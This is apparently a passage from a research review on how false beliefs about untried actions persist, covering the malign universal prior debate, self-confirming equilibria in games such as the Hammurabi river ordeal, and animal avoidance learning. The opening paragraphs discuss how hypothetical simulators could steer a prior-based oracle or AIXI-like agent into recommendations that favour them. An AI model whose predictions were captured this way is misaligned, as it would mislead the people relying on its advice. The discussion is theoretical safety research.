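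Wyeth was only partly persuaded and still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The argument requires the simulators' universe to be simple and to produce intelligent life quickly, since specifying a very late time takes extra bits. The simulators must also have enormous computing power and care about influencing worlds they will never see, and they may have to coordinate with rivals in other universes.

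If different simulators want different things, their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with complexity that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. For an agent like the one in the example, the influence would cancel only if hypotheses that predict rewards for taking B had equal weight, and nobody has shown that such hypotheses exist.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a different doubt: simulators would have to understand the prior well enough to control it, and do so with less computing power than it takes to use the prior. According to a reply, such gaps in computing power are common because a problem nearly always has several algorithms, some far more efficient than others.

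That dispute matters most for priors that penalise long running times. Taylor doubts that such priors would rule out simulated universes altogether, because a hypothesis could use general reasoning about what an alien civilisation would do instead of simulating it atom by atom, and this reasoning could be both short and fast. A commenter on Taylor's post objects that the hypothesis would still have to compute which output the aliens chose.

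David Matolcsi (2024) suggests giving more weight to the cases where a decision matters most. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, humanity asks an oracle whether its president will later approve of going to war with an alien civilisation or of giving in to it. The oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation whose makers favour the aliens and will show it a disappointed president if it recommends war. It therefore predicts that giving in will turn out better.

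Matolcsi argues that the mistake was to ask for probabilities. Suppose there are a thousand simulated oracles for every real one, but the real decision affects a million times as much. Then the real case should count a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together. This reasoning works for an agent that cares about the consequences of its decision, but not for one like AIXI, which maximises its own rewards. A reward of 0.51 is worth the same to AIXI whether it comes from a simulation or the real world.

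Wyeth also gives a reason to expect the fear of simulators to fade. Simulators would interfere at pivotal moments, which Wyeth takes to be moments with short descriptions. Such moments are rare: fewer than 1,024 of an agent's first million moments can have a description shorter than 10 bits. As they pass without interference, the agent should gradually learn that it is not in this kind of simulation, though that could take many years. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, replies that simulators could keep starting new simulations from the latest state of the real world, so their combined weight would not fall.

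Even without Wei Dai's reply, Wyeth's argument applies only to simulators who would interfere whatever the agent did. If they punish only disobedience, an obedient agent expects to see no interference whether they exist or not. Pivotal moments would still become rarer, but the agent would learn nothing from their passing about what would have happened if it had disobeyed.

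## A false belief that survives in a game

Every case so far has involved a single learner. A false belief about an untried action can also survive among many people who learn from one another's behaviour. Each may reason correctly and predict accurately what the others do, yet be wrong about what would happen if somebody did something new.

### Beliefs that are right only where play goes

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Its standard notion of stability is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best available given the others' actual plans. Each player therefore chooses as if they knew what would happen if they alone acted differently.

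*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) proposed a weaker notion than Nash equilibrium. Each player's plan is still a best response to their beliefs about the others, but those beliefs only have to be correct about what happens when all players follow their plans, and may be wrong about everything else. Play can then repeat forever without anyone seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

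Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give an example in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. A policy maker chooses high or low inflation, and consumers respond with high or low unemployment. The policy maker gets a payoff of 2 if unemployment is low and another 1 if inflation is low. Consumers would in fact choose low unemployment either way, but the policy maker believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment. It therefore expects a payoff of 1 from low inflation and 2 from high inflation. It chooses high inflation, sees the low unemployment it predicted, and never learns that low inflation would have given it 3.

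The same behaviour can occur in a Nash equilibrium if consumers really do plan to respond to low inflation with high unemployment. They would have no good reason to carry out this plan, but a Nash equilibrium doesn't require one, since low inflation never happens. Self-confirming and Nash equilibria can lead to different behaviour when players disagree about a third player, when people in the same role hold different beliefs, or when players are wrong about chance events.

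Fudenberg and Levine call an objectively false belief a superstition. Their best-known example concerns a chance event.

### The river and the lightning

The second law of the Code of Hammurabi, from ancient Babylon, required an accused man to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to rely on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. A simpler belief would be that lightning strikes criminals, and a ruler who could make people believe it would need no witnesses or trials. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) explains why the belief about the river might last longer.

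The game in *Superstition and Rational Learning* has two players, a suspect and an accuser. The suspect first decides whether to commit a crime. If the suspect commits it, the accuser names either the suspect or an innocent third person. Whoever is named goes into the river and drowns with probability 0.5. If that person survives, the accuser is penalized. Suppose drowning and the accuser's penalty each have a payoff of −10, the crime is worth 2 to the suspect, and a false accusation is worth 2 to the accuser. The average results are as follows.

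| | Suspect | Accuser, in fact | Accuser, as believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crime | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crime and a true accusation | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| Crime and a false accusation | 2 | −3 | −8 |

Accusers believe that the river always spares the innocent. If so, a liar would certainly suffer the penalty and get 2 − 10 = −8. Telling the truth gives −5, because half of the guilty survive. Accusers therefore plan to tell the truth, and a suspect who expects this commits no crime. In fact, lying would give an accuser −3, which is better than −5, but accusers don't find this out because they never lie.

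A false belief can survive in this game because the river makes the accuser's result depend on chance. Suppose instead that a true accusation always led to the criminal's punishment and that accusers ran no risk. An accuser would then get 2 from lying and 0 from telling the truth. Accusers would know this without any experience, so they would lie, and criminals would gain from their crimes.

The lightning game has no accuser. People believe that lightning strikes every criminal, although in fact it is just as likely to strike anyone else. If nobody commits a crime, nobody sees evidence against this belief, so a society without crime is again a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a suspect who knew the true chance of being struck would commit crimes.

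### Why the lightning threat collapses

Fudenberg and Levine model a large population in which each person plays a fixed number of rounds, each with new random partners, before a newcomer replaces them. People learn only from their own games. Newcomers may be nearly sure of what their elders taught them, but they don't rule anything out.

A calculation with two hypotheses shows what a patient newcomer does about the lightning. Suppose that chance strikes are rare enough to ignore and that a strike costs 10. Let w be the weight the newcomer gives to the threat. Committing one crime brings a loss of 8 if the threat is real. If it isn't, the newcomer gains 2 from this crime and from every later one. The trial is worthwhile if

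2(1 − w)/(1 − γ) > 8w.

For γ = 0.99, this holds for any w below about 0.96. A newcomer who is 99% sure of the threat needs a γ above about 0.9975. For any w below 1, a patient enough newcomer tries a crime, sees no lightning and goes on committing crimes.

Patience helps here because the punishment, unlike a fatal test, doesn't end the game. Fudenberg and Levine suggest thinking of each player as a family or criminal gang, which outlives its members and remembers what happened to them.

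### Why the river can survive

Newcomers in the river game also try a few crimes. Truthful accusers name them, so they learn that they lose an average of 3 per crime, and they stop. Their belief that crime leaves them worse off is correct as long as accusers tell the truth. Only the accusers' belief about the river is false, and accusers can test it only when somebody else has committed a crime.

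Let c be the chance that an accuser faces a crime in any given round, and let w now be the weight on the superstition about the river. Lying is 3 worse than telling the truth if the superstition is true and 2 better if it is false. Even if a single lie always revealed which is the case, it would be worth trying only if

2(1 − w)(1 + cγ/(1 − γ)) > 3w.

The table shows the largest weight at which the accuser would still try a lie.

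| Chance of facing a crime in a round | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.985 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

An accuser who is 90% sure of the superstition would test it if every round brought a crime. If only one round in a hundred brings one, the accuser tells the truth even with γ = 0.999, because the next chance to profit from the discovery is too far away.

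Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 roughly makes up for crime becoming ten times rarer, so the result depends on which changes faster. Suspects in the model experiment with crime mostly when they are young, so the longer people live, the smaller the share of rounds with a crime. Fudenberg and Levine first let lifetimes grow without limit and then let γ approach 1, so for each γ, crime becomes too rare for accusers to experiment. If something else kept crime at a fixed rate, sufficiently patient accusers would test the superstition and abandon it.

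For the false belief to survive, accusers must also be unable to create their own opportunities to test it. A murderer who blames someone else can test the river whenever he likes, but a witness in the town square has to wait for a crime to happen there, and people would soon distrust anyone who kept turning up as a witness.

The theorem shows only that the superstition can survive. The proof uses initial beliefs that strongly favour it, and in the example an accuser with a weight below 0.4 would lie at the first opportunity. The theorem is also weak evidence about Babylon, because the game only loosely resembles the Code and Fudenberg and Levine had little information about how many crimes of the time were public.

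### One step off the path and two

The superstition about lightning is one step off the path of play, because one departure from normal behaviour, a crime, is enough to test it. The superstition about the river is two steps off, because testing it takes a crime and then a lie. Patient players test a belief when their own departure is enough to do so, but they may never test one if someone else has to depart first.

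Fudenberg and Levine define a subgame-confirmed equilibrium to describe which false beliefs can survive. It is a Nash equilibrium in which, after any single departure, play in the rest of the game is a self-confirming equilibrium. Players must therefore have correct beliefs about what follows one departure, but they can still be wrong about what follows a second.

They prove that patient learning can sustain the behaviour in any such equilibrium if everyone sees all earlier moves, nobody moves twice, nobody randomises, and no two of a player's own actions can lead to a tie in that player's payoff. Anything that patient learning sustains must be a Nash equilibrium, which rules out the lightning threat.

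In another of their examples, such a belief can make everyone worse off. Three players move in turn, and each can stop the game or continue. Whoever stops gets 1 and the others get 0, but if all three continue, each gets 2. The third player would continue, but the second wrongly expects the third to stop, and so would stop first. The first player therefore stops. Patient first players sometimes try continuing and see the second player stop, so they are right about what the second would do. The second player moves only during these rare trials, so it is hardly worth finding out what the third would do.

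Patient learning leaves no such errors in a game with at most two moves in a row, no ties and no chance events. But people in laboratory experiments may have too few rounds to learn even about single departures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. According to Fudenberg and Levine, responders knowingly gave up money by refusing low offers, but proposers lost three to five times as much because they didn't know how people would respond to other offers. It takes several rounds to estimate how often people refuse a particular offer, and subjects typically played only about ten.

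### Policies that expose their own mistakes

Some superstitions lead people to try a bad action rather than avoid a good one, and experience then corrects the false belief. Fudenberg and Levine use this difference to reinterpret an argument by the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in the 1970s that a relation estimated under one government policy may change under another.

In one illustration, a peasant can eat a stock of seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. A dictator takes 1 unit of the harvest as a low tax or all 4 as a high tax. The dictator has promised to set the high tax only in wartime, which is half the time, so the peasant expects to keep 1.5 and plants. An econometrician notices that the high tax raises 4 and the low tax only 1, and recommends the high tax every year. When the dictator follows this advice, the peasant eats the seed and revenue falls to zero,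 which is evidence that the advice was wrong.

A second example shows the opposite error. An international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to foreign investors. Each investment creates total welfare of 3 under monopoly and 4 under competition. An investor would invest under either policy, but if only one country refuses to grant monopolies, the investor puts everything into the other. Occasionally one country does refuse, so the agency observes welfare of zero without a monopoly and slightly more than 3 with one. It keeps monopolies in both countries and never learns that each would get 4 if both abolished them. Its evidence about refusing monopolies is misleading because only one country at a time has refused.

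A mistake can cause large losses even if experience reveals it. Fudenberg and Levine simulated a policy maker choosing between a familiar policy worth 0 and a new one that yields 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails. The last two columns give the share of discounted time the policy maker spent on the better policy.

| Average expected from the new policy | True average | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
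| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.102 | 0.392 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.061 | 0.475 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.506 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The optimist always discovers the error eventually but spends time on the worse policy first. The pessimist, like the seller with two prices, may never experiment or may give up after bad luck. But a pessimist who does experiment can learn quickly, because the action that reveals the truth is also the better one. With γ = 0.9, a policy maker who expected the new policy to average −0.2 when its true average was 0.9 spent 96.5% of discounted time on the better policy. In the mirror case of mistaken optimism, the policy maker spent 70.6% of discounted time on the better policy.

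### One decision-maker and an urn

A self-confirming equilibrium can involve just one player. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, define a version for a decision-maker who repeatedly faces random events with fixed but unknown probabilities. The decision-maker's action must have the highest expected payoff for the current round, given their belief, and that belief must give weight only to hypotheses that are correct about the results of that action.

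In one example, a person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. They don't know these numbers and learn only whether each bet wins. If they always bet on green, they discover that it wins 39% of the time, but not how the other 61% is split between black and yellow. If they expect equal numbers of each, they put the chance of black at about 31% and stay with green, although black would win half the time. Seeing the colour of each ball drawn would soon correct the mistake, even if they kept betting on green.

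The decision-maker may experiment at first, but Battigalli and colleagues report that actions and beliefs converge with probability 1 to a self-confirming equilibrium. In games with several learners, convergence isn't guaranteed.

They also show that of two self-confirming policies, the one that reveals more about the world does at least as well as the other. Suppose policy X reveals everything that policy Y reveals. Someone who has settled on X then knows how well Y would do and still prefers X, so X must be at least as good.

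Battigalli and colleagues apply the theory to a central bank that can learn from data how inflation and unemployment move together, but not how its policy directly affects unemployment. The bank can therefore settle on too much inflation because it wrongly believes that inflation lowers unemployment, or on zero inflation because it doesn't realize that inflation would lower unemployment. They see no easy remedy, since large experiments on a society can be very costly and the results of small ones may not carry over.

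### Disliking unknown probabilities

Many people prefer a risk with known probabilities to one with unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) shows that this preference favours whatever a person already does, because long experience of an action reveals how often each result occurs, while the probabilities for untried actions remain unknown.

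In one game, a player can stop and get 1, or continue and choose heads or tails against an opponent, with 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. If opponents choose heads half the time, continuing is worth 2. A player who always stops never sees what opponents choose. Suppose a player believes that opponents either all choose heads or all choose tails, and that the two are equally likely. If that player cares only about the expected payoff, continuing is still worth 2, so they would not stop.

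To model ambiguity aversion, Battigalli and colleagues transform the expected payoff under each hypothesis before averaging, then reverse the transformation. If the transformation is to raise payoffs to the power 1/α, continuing is worth

(½ × 4^(1/α) + ½ × 0^(1/α))^α = 4/2^α.

This equals 2 when α = 1 (no ambiguity aversion), 1 when α = 2, and 0.5 when α = 3. When α is 2 or more, the player can rationally stop forever. Unlike the agent with a dogmatic prior, this player doesn't expect a disaster. Under either hypothesis, one of the two choices is certain to win, but the player doesn't know which.

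If players observe their own payoffs, more ambiguity aversion never removes a self-confirming equilibrium and may add new ones. If what they learn also doesn't depend on what they do, ambiguity aversion makes no difference, because they learn the value of every action and every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* that the actions with unknown probabilities are the ones a person can expect to learn from. Ambiguity aversion therefore discourages experiments and makes a person more likely to end up in what the paper calls a "certainty trap". This can happen even where ambiguity aversion adds no new self-confirming actions.

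### What other learners change

A lone agent's odds about an untried action can stay fixed forever, but in a game other people may change their behaviour and provide new evidence. If crime rises in the river game, accusers get more chances to test their belief and more reason to do so. But changing behaviour can also mislead players. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) explains that players who assume others behave according to fixed probabilities have the wrong model of the world while those others are still learning. The results about superstitions avoid this problem by considering steady states, in which individuals learn and age but the population behaves the same way from round to round.

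Players can also share evidence. Suppose 100 accusers each face a crime in one round in a hundred, tell one another everything, and care equally about everyone's results. Each then has about as much reason to test the river as a lone accuser who faces a crime in every round. With γ = 0.99, a weight of 0.9 on the superstition would no longer deter them.

Sharing evidence about the river would be difficult, however. Bystanders who believe in the river take an innocent person's drowning as proof of guilt and their survival as proof of innocence, so every public trial seems to confirm the superstition. The liar knows that the victim was innocent, but couldn't tell anyone without confessing to a false accusation.

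A superstition may also benefit people other than the one who holds it. In the river game, the accusers' mistaken belief keeps everyone's payoff at 0. If the accusers learned the truth, suspects would gain 2 from each crime, accusers would lose 3 and innocent people would drown. Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi*, concluded that Hammurabi's law relies on as much superstition as patient, rational learning allows.

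Others may spread false beliefs for their own ends. Battigalli and colleagues describe research by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul on an expert who knows how the economy works and advises a policy maker while pursuing a private agenda. The policy maker trusts the expert as long as the data fit the advice, so the expert can mislead them only about things the resulting policy will never test.

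## Animals that keep avoiding a shock that no longer comes

A dog that has learned to jump away from an electric shock may keep jumping long after the experimenter has switched the shock off. As long as it keeps jumping, it never finds out that staying put is now safe. This looks like a self-confirming belief in a real animal. Psychologists have been testing what keeps the behaviour going, and what ends it, since the 1950s.

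### The dogs and the buzzer

Escaping a shock is different from avoiding it. In an example from Solomon (1964), a gate opens and a rat can run down an alley to a safe box. If the shock starts as the gate opens, the rat learns to escape it. If the shock starts five seconds later, the rat usually learns to run fast enough to avoid it.

Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published the best-known experiments on avoidance in 1953. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, describe how dogs learned to jump over a barrier when a buzzer sounded, before the shock came. The dogs kept jumping at the buzzer even after the experimenters turned the shock off for good.

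Suppose a dog considers two hypotheses.

| | If the dog jumps | If the dog stays |
|---|---|---|
| "The shock is on" | No shock | Shock |
| "The shock is off" | No shock | No shock |

Both hypotheses predict the same result for a jump, so jumping leaves their odds unchanged. Staying once would settle the question.

### Relief as a reward

Early theorists found it hard to explain why animals learn to avoid shocks at all. *Safety out of control* (2016) explains that the reward for a successful jump seems to be the absence of a shock, but shocks are absent nearly all the time, whatever the animal does.

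Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory offered a solution. The animal first learns to fear the buzzer because shocks follow it. Jumping then takes the animal away from the buzzer or ends the sound, which reduces its fear, and the relief rewards the jump. On this theory, the animal is escaping from the buzzer, and avoiding the shock is a by-product. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026), the theory's basic ideas still guide research on avoidance.

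If fear drives the jumping, though, the jumping should stop when the fear does. Fear of a buzzer normally fades after enough buzzes without a shock, yet Solomon's dogs kept jumping. Krypotos and colleagues list other findings that the theory doesn't easily explain. Rats learn to avoid shocks that arrive at fixed intervals with no warning signal, although the passage of time may itself serve as one. Animals also learn to avoid shocks when their response doesn't end the warning signal.

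The theory influenced exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. Therapists tried not to end a session while the patient was still very afraid, because the relief of leaving might reward avoidance. But in experiments, patients improved about equally whether they stopped while their fear was high or low.

### Expecting a shock

In 1973, Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that an animal avoiding a shock expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it doesn't. It prefers no shock, so it jumps. Each jump confirms the first expectation and leaves the second untested. This is very close to a self-confirming equilibrium. The proposal also explains how a dog can jump without being afraid, because it expects the jump to prevent the shock.

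Peter Lovibond later added that fear comes from expecting a shock. An animal that has grown calm should therefore become frightened again as soon as it can't make its usual response.

Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, saw this happen in people. In their first experiment, 20 participants watched pictures of a desk lamp. An uncomfortable shock followed when the lamp turned blue, but not when it turned yellow. Over the next eight blue trials, participants could cancel the shock by clicking a red button, and they rated the blue lamp as less and less dangerous. When the button disappeared, the ratings jumped back to about where they had been before it was introduced. The safe trials had not changed what participants believed would happen if they didn't click.

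Jan De Houwer and colleagues taught participants that pressing key X prevented the shock that otherwise followed picture A. They then added trials in which pressing X by itself led to a shock. Participants still rated a shock as less likely when they could press X in response to A than when they couldn't, so punishing the response had not removed their belief that it worked after A.

Some patients maintain a fear in a similar way. Krypotos and colleagues describe people who fear having a panic attack on a plane and will fly only with a tranquilliser in their pocket. Every uneventful flight is then compatible with the belief that flying without the pill would have gone badly.

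### How long a rational animal would keep jumping

The expectancy account doesn't imply that an animal should avoid forever. Unlike a fatal test, staying put costs the dog at most one shock, and it can jump again next time. Let a shock cost 1, let a jump cost c, and let w be the weight the dog gives to "the shock is on". Always jumping has a total discounted cost of c/(1 − γ). Staying once costs nothing, then or later, if the shock is off. If it is on, the dog pays 1 now and c on every later trial. The test is therefore worthwhile if

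w(1 + cγ/(1 − γ)) < c/(1 − γ).

This assumes that the shock is either on forever or off forever. A more open-minded dog might have just received a shock but think there is a 1% chance, before each later trial, that the shocks end for good. While it jumps, it sees nothing new, yet its weight on "the shock is on" shrinks by 1% per trial. Its best plan is to jump n times, stay once, and start again if it gets a shock. The expected cost C of this plan satisfies

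C = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ × (1 + γC),

and the dog should choose the n that makes C smallest. The results for γ = 0.99 are as follows.

| Cost of a jump, relative to a shock | Largest weight on "the shock is on" at which a test is worthwhile, if nothing can change | Jumps before a test, if the shocks may end |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.92 | about 40 |
| 1/100 | 0.50 | about 130 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09 | about 300 |

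If jumping takes little effort and the dog rules out change, believing there is a 10% chance of a shock is enough to keep it jumping forever. If the dog allows for change, it eventually tests its belief by not jumping, even without new evidence, though someone who watched it for 200 trials might conclude that it would never stop. In both columns, an animal should test sooner if avoiding the shock takes more effort.

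### Learning without hypotheses

Animals may not do any of these calculations. Reinforcement-learning models produce similar behaviour with a much simpler mechanism. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* (2014) describes a common type with two parts. A critic learns how good or bad each situation is, and an actor learns which responses lead to better results than the critic predicted.

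Suppose the buzzer has a value of −1 because shocks used to follow it, safety has a value of 0, and each jump carries a penalty of 0.05. The critic predicts −1, but the first successful jump yields −0.05. The difference of 0.95 reinforces jumping in the actor, as relief does in Mowrer's theory. If the critic also moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards the result after each jump, the buzzer's value rises to −0.15 after ten jumps and −0.06 after 20. By then the animal has little fear left and a jump brings almost no relief, but nothing has weakened the actor's habit of jumping, so the avoidance continues.

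The moments just before the shock would have come keep their old values because the animal has already jumped by then and can't revise them. If someone blocks the jump, the animal experiences these moments and its fear returns, as it did when the red button disappeared. The animal also experiences them when it is slow to jump, and after enough delays without a shock, waiting becomes more attractive than the effort of jumping. The simulated animal never delays in order to gather information, so unless someone blocks the jump, it learns that the shocks have stopped only when it happens to be slow.

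*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018) compares a model of this type with an experiment on rodents. At first, the animals received shocks about ten seconds after a light came on and had no way to avoid them. The experimenters then turned off the shocks and, at the same time, made it possible to jump to safety. Even without shocks, the animals jumped sooner and sooner over the next 20 trials. They kept jumping early for many trials, but this wore off, and after 270 trials they were waiting past the time when the shock used to come.

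These animals acquired the habit after the danger had ended, and they lost it without anyone stopping them from jumping. Their persistence fits the expectancy account, but explaining their recovery requires something more, such as occasional lapses in jumping or a belief that the world can change.

### When avoidance has a price

A dog loses very little by jumping, but researchers now often use a task in which a rat has to give up food to stay safe. A hungry rat presses a bar for sugar pellets. From time to time, a 30-second tone plays and ends with a two-second shock through the floor. The rat can avoid the shock by standing on a small platform, but it can't reach the bar from there.

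In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, Bravo-Rivera, Roman-Ortiz and colleagues (2015) trained 23 rats on this task for ten days. They then played 15 tones a day for two days without shocks, leaving the platform in place. On the first of these days, the rats' time on the platform fell from 66% to 10% of the tone's duration. In a test after the second day it averaged 24%, but seven of the 23 rats still spent more than 40% of the tone there.

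Most of the rats therefore stopped avoiding, although they were free to continue. Unlike the dogs behind their barrier, they could also check for danger without fully leaving safety. Bravo-Rivera and colleagues mention that rats typically test the floor bars with their two front paws during the tone, though a rat that does this still gets a shock if there is one.

A more recent study, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers, 2024), found even less persistence in rats trained for only two days. In one experiment, the rats could still use the platform during the four days of tones without shocks that followed. Avoidance dropped after one day, and no rat met the criterion for persistence, which was spending more than half the tone on the platform at the start of the third day. In another experiment, with only two shock-free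 days, two of 11 rats still avoided for more than half the tone in later tests.

Each rat with a platform had a partner without one that received the same tones and shocks. If avoidance hides the evidence, rats with a platform should lose their fear more slowly than their partners once the shocks stop. López-Moraga and colleagues predicted this for the experiment in which the platform stayed, but didn't find it. They suggest that the rats left the platform early enough to learn that the tone had become harmless, because staying on it meant missing food. They add that the short training may have left the avoidance weak, and that stepping on the platform, unlike the response in many older experiments, doesn't end the warning tone.

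Adding a drawback to avoidance has the effect we would expect from the table above, and there is a parallel in people. In the task described in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* (2021), participants set their level of avoidance anywhere from 0% to 100%. More avoidance means fewer shocks but also less of a competing reward. The task builds on earlier findings that people avoid less when such a reward is at stake, and so expose themselves to what they fear.

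### Blocking the response

If untested expectations keep an animal jumping, preventing the jump should supply the missing evidence. Solomon's group blocked nine dogs with a glass barrier. When they removed it, some of the dogs stopped jumping and others didn't. Vervliet and Indekeu report that blocking worked better in later studies, which used rats and weaker shocks. It ended avoidance sooner than shock-free trials alone did, but never immediately.

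Their own participants showed the same mixture. After the red button disappeared, they saw the blue lamp 8 or 12 more times without a shock, and their fear faded. The button then came back for four trials with each lamp colour. Participants clicked less than before overall, but still much more for blue than for yellow. Clicking had no downside, so even a faint suspicion about the blue lamp was enough reason to click.

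The next result is harder to explain this way. When the experimenters took the button away again, participants rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than they had just before, although no shock had followed it for at least a dozen trials. An agent that follows Bayes' rule doesn't treat its own clicks as evidence of danger. But it could have taken the button's return as a sign that the shocks were back too, since the two had occurred together earlier.

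In a second experiment, Bravo-Rivera and colleagues removed the platform after training and played tones without shocks for three to five days, until 22 rats were pressing the bar almost normally. They then put the platform back. The rats froze for only 7% of the tone, compared with 26% in the first experiment, so most of their fear had gone. But 27% of them still spent more than 40% of the tone on the platform, almost the same share as before.

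Like a malign hypothesis, the hypothesis that the tone is dangerous only when there is a platform predicts each harmless tone the rat heard during treatment as well as the truth does. The treatment therefore provides no evidence against it.

*Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (Martínez-Rivera, Sánchez-Navarro and colleagues, 2020) found signs that rats do learn something of this kind. The experimenters blocked the platform with a plastic barrier during four days of tones without shocks. When they removed the barrier, many rats went straight back to the platform. An hour later, they retested some of these rats. Among the rats with the longest training, those tested without the barrier still spent 70% of the tone on the platform, down from 87%. For the others, the experimenters put the barrier in a different corner, where it blocked nothing, and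 their time on the platform fell from 89% to 29%. The barrier had first appeared when the shocks stopped, and the rats now seemed to treat it as a sign of safety.

This may also be why, in a second experiment by Vervliet and Indekeu, telling participants not to click worked better than removing the button. When these participants learned that the blue lamp was safe, they were in a situation more like the one in which they would later have to choose.

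### More practice, more persistence

Martínez-Rivera and colleagues mainly wanted to study the effect of long practice, because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have repeated their rituals for years. They trained 38 rats for eight days and 40 rats for 20 days, with nine tones a day. At the end of training, the two groups behaved almost identically, spending 89% to 90% of the tone on the platform. After four days with the platform blocked, the groups differed greatly.

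| | 8 days of training | 20 days of training |
|---|---|---|
| Tones during training | 72 | 180 |
| Average number of shocks received | 18.0 | 20.7 |
| Rats that still avoided for at least 70% of the tone | 37% | 75% |

This result counts against the analogy with a Bayesian agent. The additional 108 tones brought fewer than three more shocks per rat. During the other tones, the rats were safe on the platform and learned nothing about what would have happened on the floor. Their odds on the two hypotheses should hardly have changed, but the share of persistent rats doubled. It seems more likely that repetition strengthened a habit than that the few late shocks taught the rats that the danger was lasting.

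A further test supports the same conclusion, though it used few animals. The experimenters removed both the barrier and the platform, so no part of the floor offered protection. Five rats with long training spent 85% of the tone in the corner where the platform had been, compared with 39% for eight rats with short training.

Krypotos and colleagues found that people tended to avoid a shape that had been paired with shocks, even when avoiding it gained them nothing. After the pairing, the experimenters detached the electrodes, so participants could no longer be shocked, and asked them to make symbolic movements towards or away from shapes on a screen. These movements didn't affect how long the shapes stayed on the screen. Participants were still faster at moving away from the shape that had come with shocks and towards a harmless one than at doing the reverse.

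The rats could still learn from evidence after avoidance had become a habit. When Martínez-Rivera and colleagues blocked the platform for ten days instead of four, the harmful effects of the longer training disappeared.

### The first trial of the next day

In an older kind of experiment, rats press a lever during a warning signal to prevent a shock. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* (Allen, Myers and colleagues, 2019) compares two strains on this task. Even after long training, Sprague Dawley rats, a common laboratory strain, usually begin each session by failing to press the lever. They receive a shock, press the lever to end it, and then avoid most of the later ones. Some researchers describe this initial failure as "testing the water" to see whether yesterday's rules still apply.

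Starting each day this way works as a test, whether or not the rats intend it as one, and an animal that does so soon discovers that the shocks have stopped. An agent that thought the rules might change overnight would have reason to behave similarly.

Wistar-Kyoto rats, an unusually timid inbred strain, are quicker to learn to press the lever, and they press it more reliably. Once trained, they avoid the shock on the first trial of each session and on nearly every trial after that. They therefore have little chance to notice when the experimenters turn off the shocks. So far, that could explain why they keep pressing for longer than the other strain.

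But these rats do press the lever less by the end of a session without shocks. By then they have left it alone and received no shock, yet they press it again on the first trial of the next session. Allen and colleagues conclude that the strain's persistence goes beyond a failure to notice that the shocks have stopped. When experimenters in one study housed the rats in pairs to reduce their anxiety, the rats gave up pressing faster within each session but still pressed at the start of the next.

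A belief that shocks may return overnight could produce this pattern, because pressing a lever takes little effort. Or the memory of safety may fade faster than the memory of danger. Fear can return with time even in animals that had little chance to avoid. López-Moraga and colleagues tested rats again a week after their last session without shocks, and fear had increased about equally in the rats trained with a platform and in their partners trained without one. The partners had been given a platform in only one earlier session, so avoidance could have hidden little of the evidence that shocks had stopped.

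People differ in a similar way. In one computer game, players can hide their spaceship when a signal warns of a bomb. Players with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress learned to hide faster and hid more than other players, but they gave up hiding about as readily once the bombs stopped coming.

### Fear without a first shock

All these animals started with good evidence for their fear, but that evidence went out of date. People can also avoid things that have never hurt them. In an experiment by Erik Augustson and Michael Dougher, participants learned to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups of four. One symbol from the first group then came with shocks, and participants could press a button to avoid the shocks. They also pressed it for two other symbols from that group, although no shock had followed either one. People can likewise learn to fear dogs by watching someone else's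 fear or hearing that dogs bite.

Some fears need no learning. Krypotos and colleagues cite experiments in which mice and deer avoided the smell of predators' urine without having met the predator. The psychologist Robert Bolles had argued that wild animals can't rely on trial and error to learn to avoid danger, because the first encounter may kill them. A mouse's inherited fear works like a high prior weight on danger, and it can outlast the predators if no mouse goes near the smell. The fear is still a reasonable starting point, since the mouse gains little by investigating and could die.

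## Acting on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time

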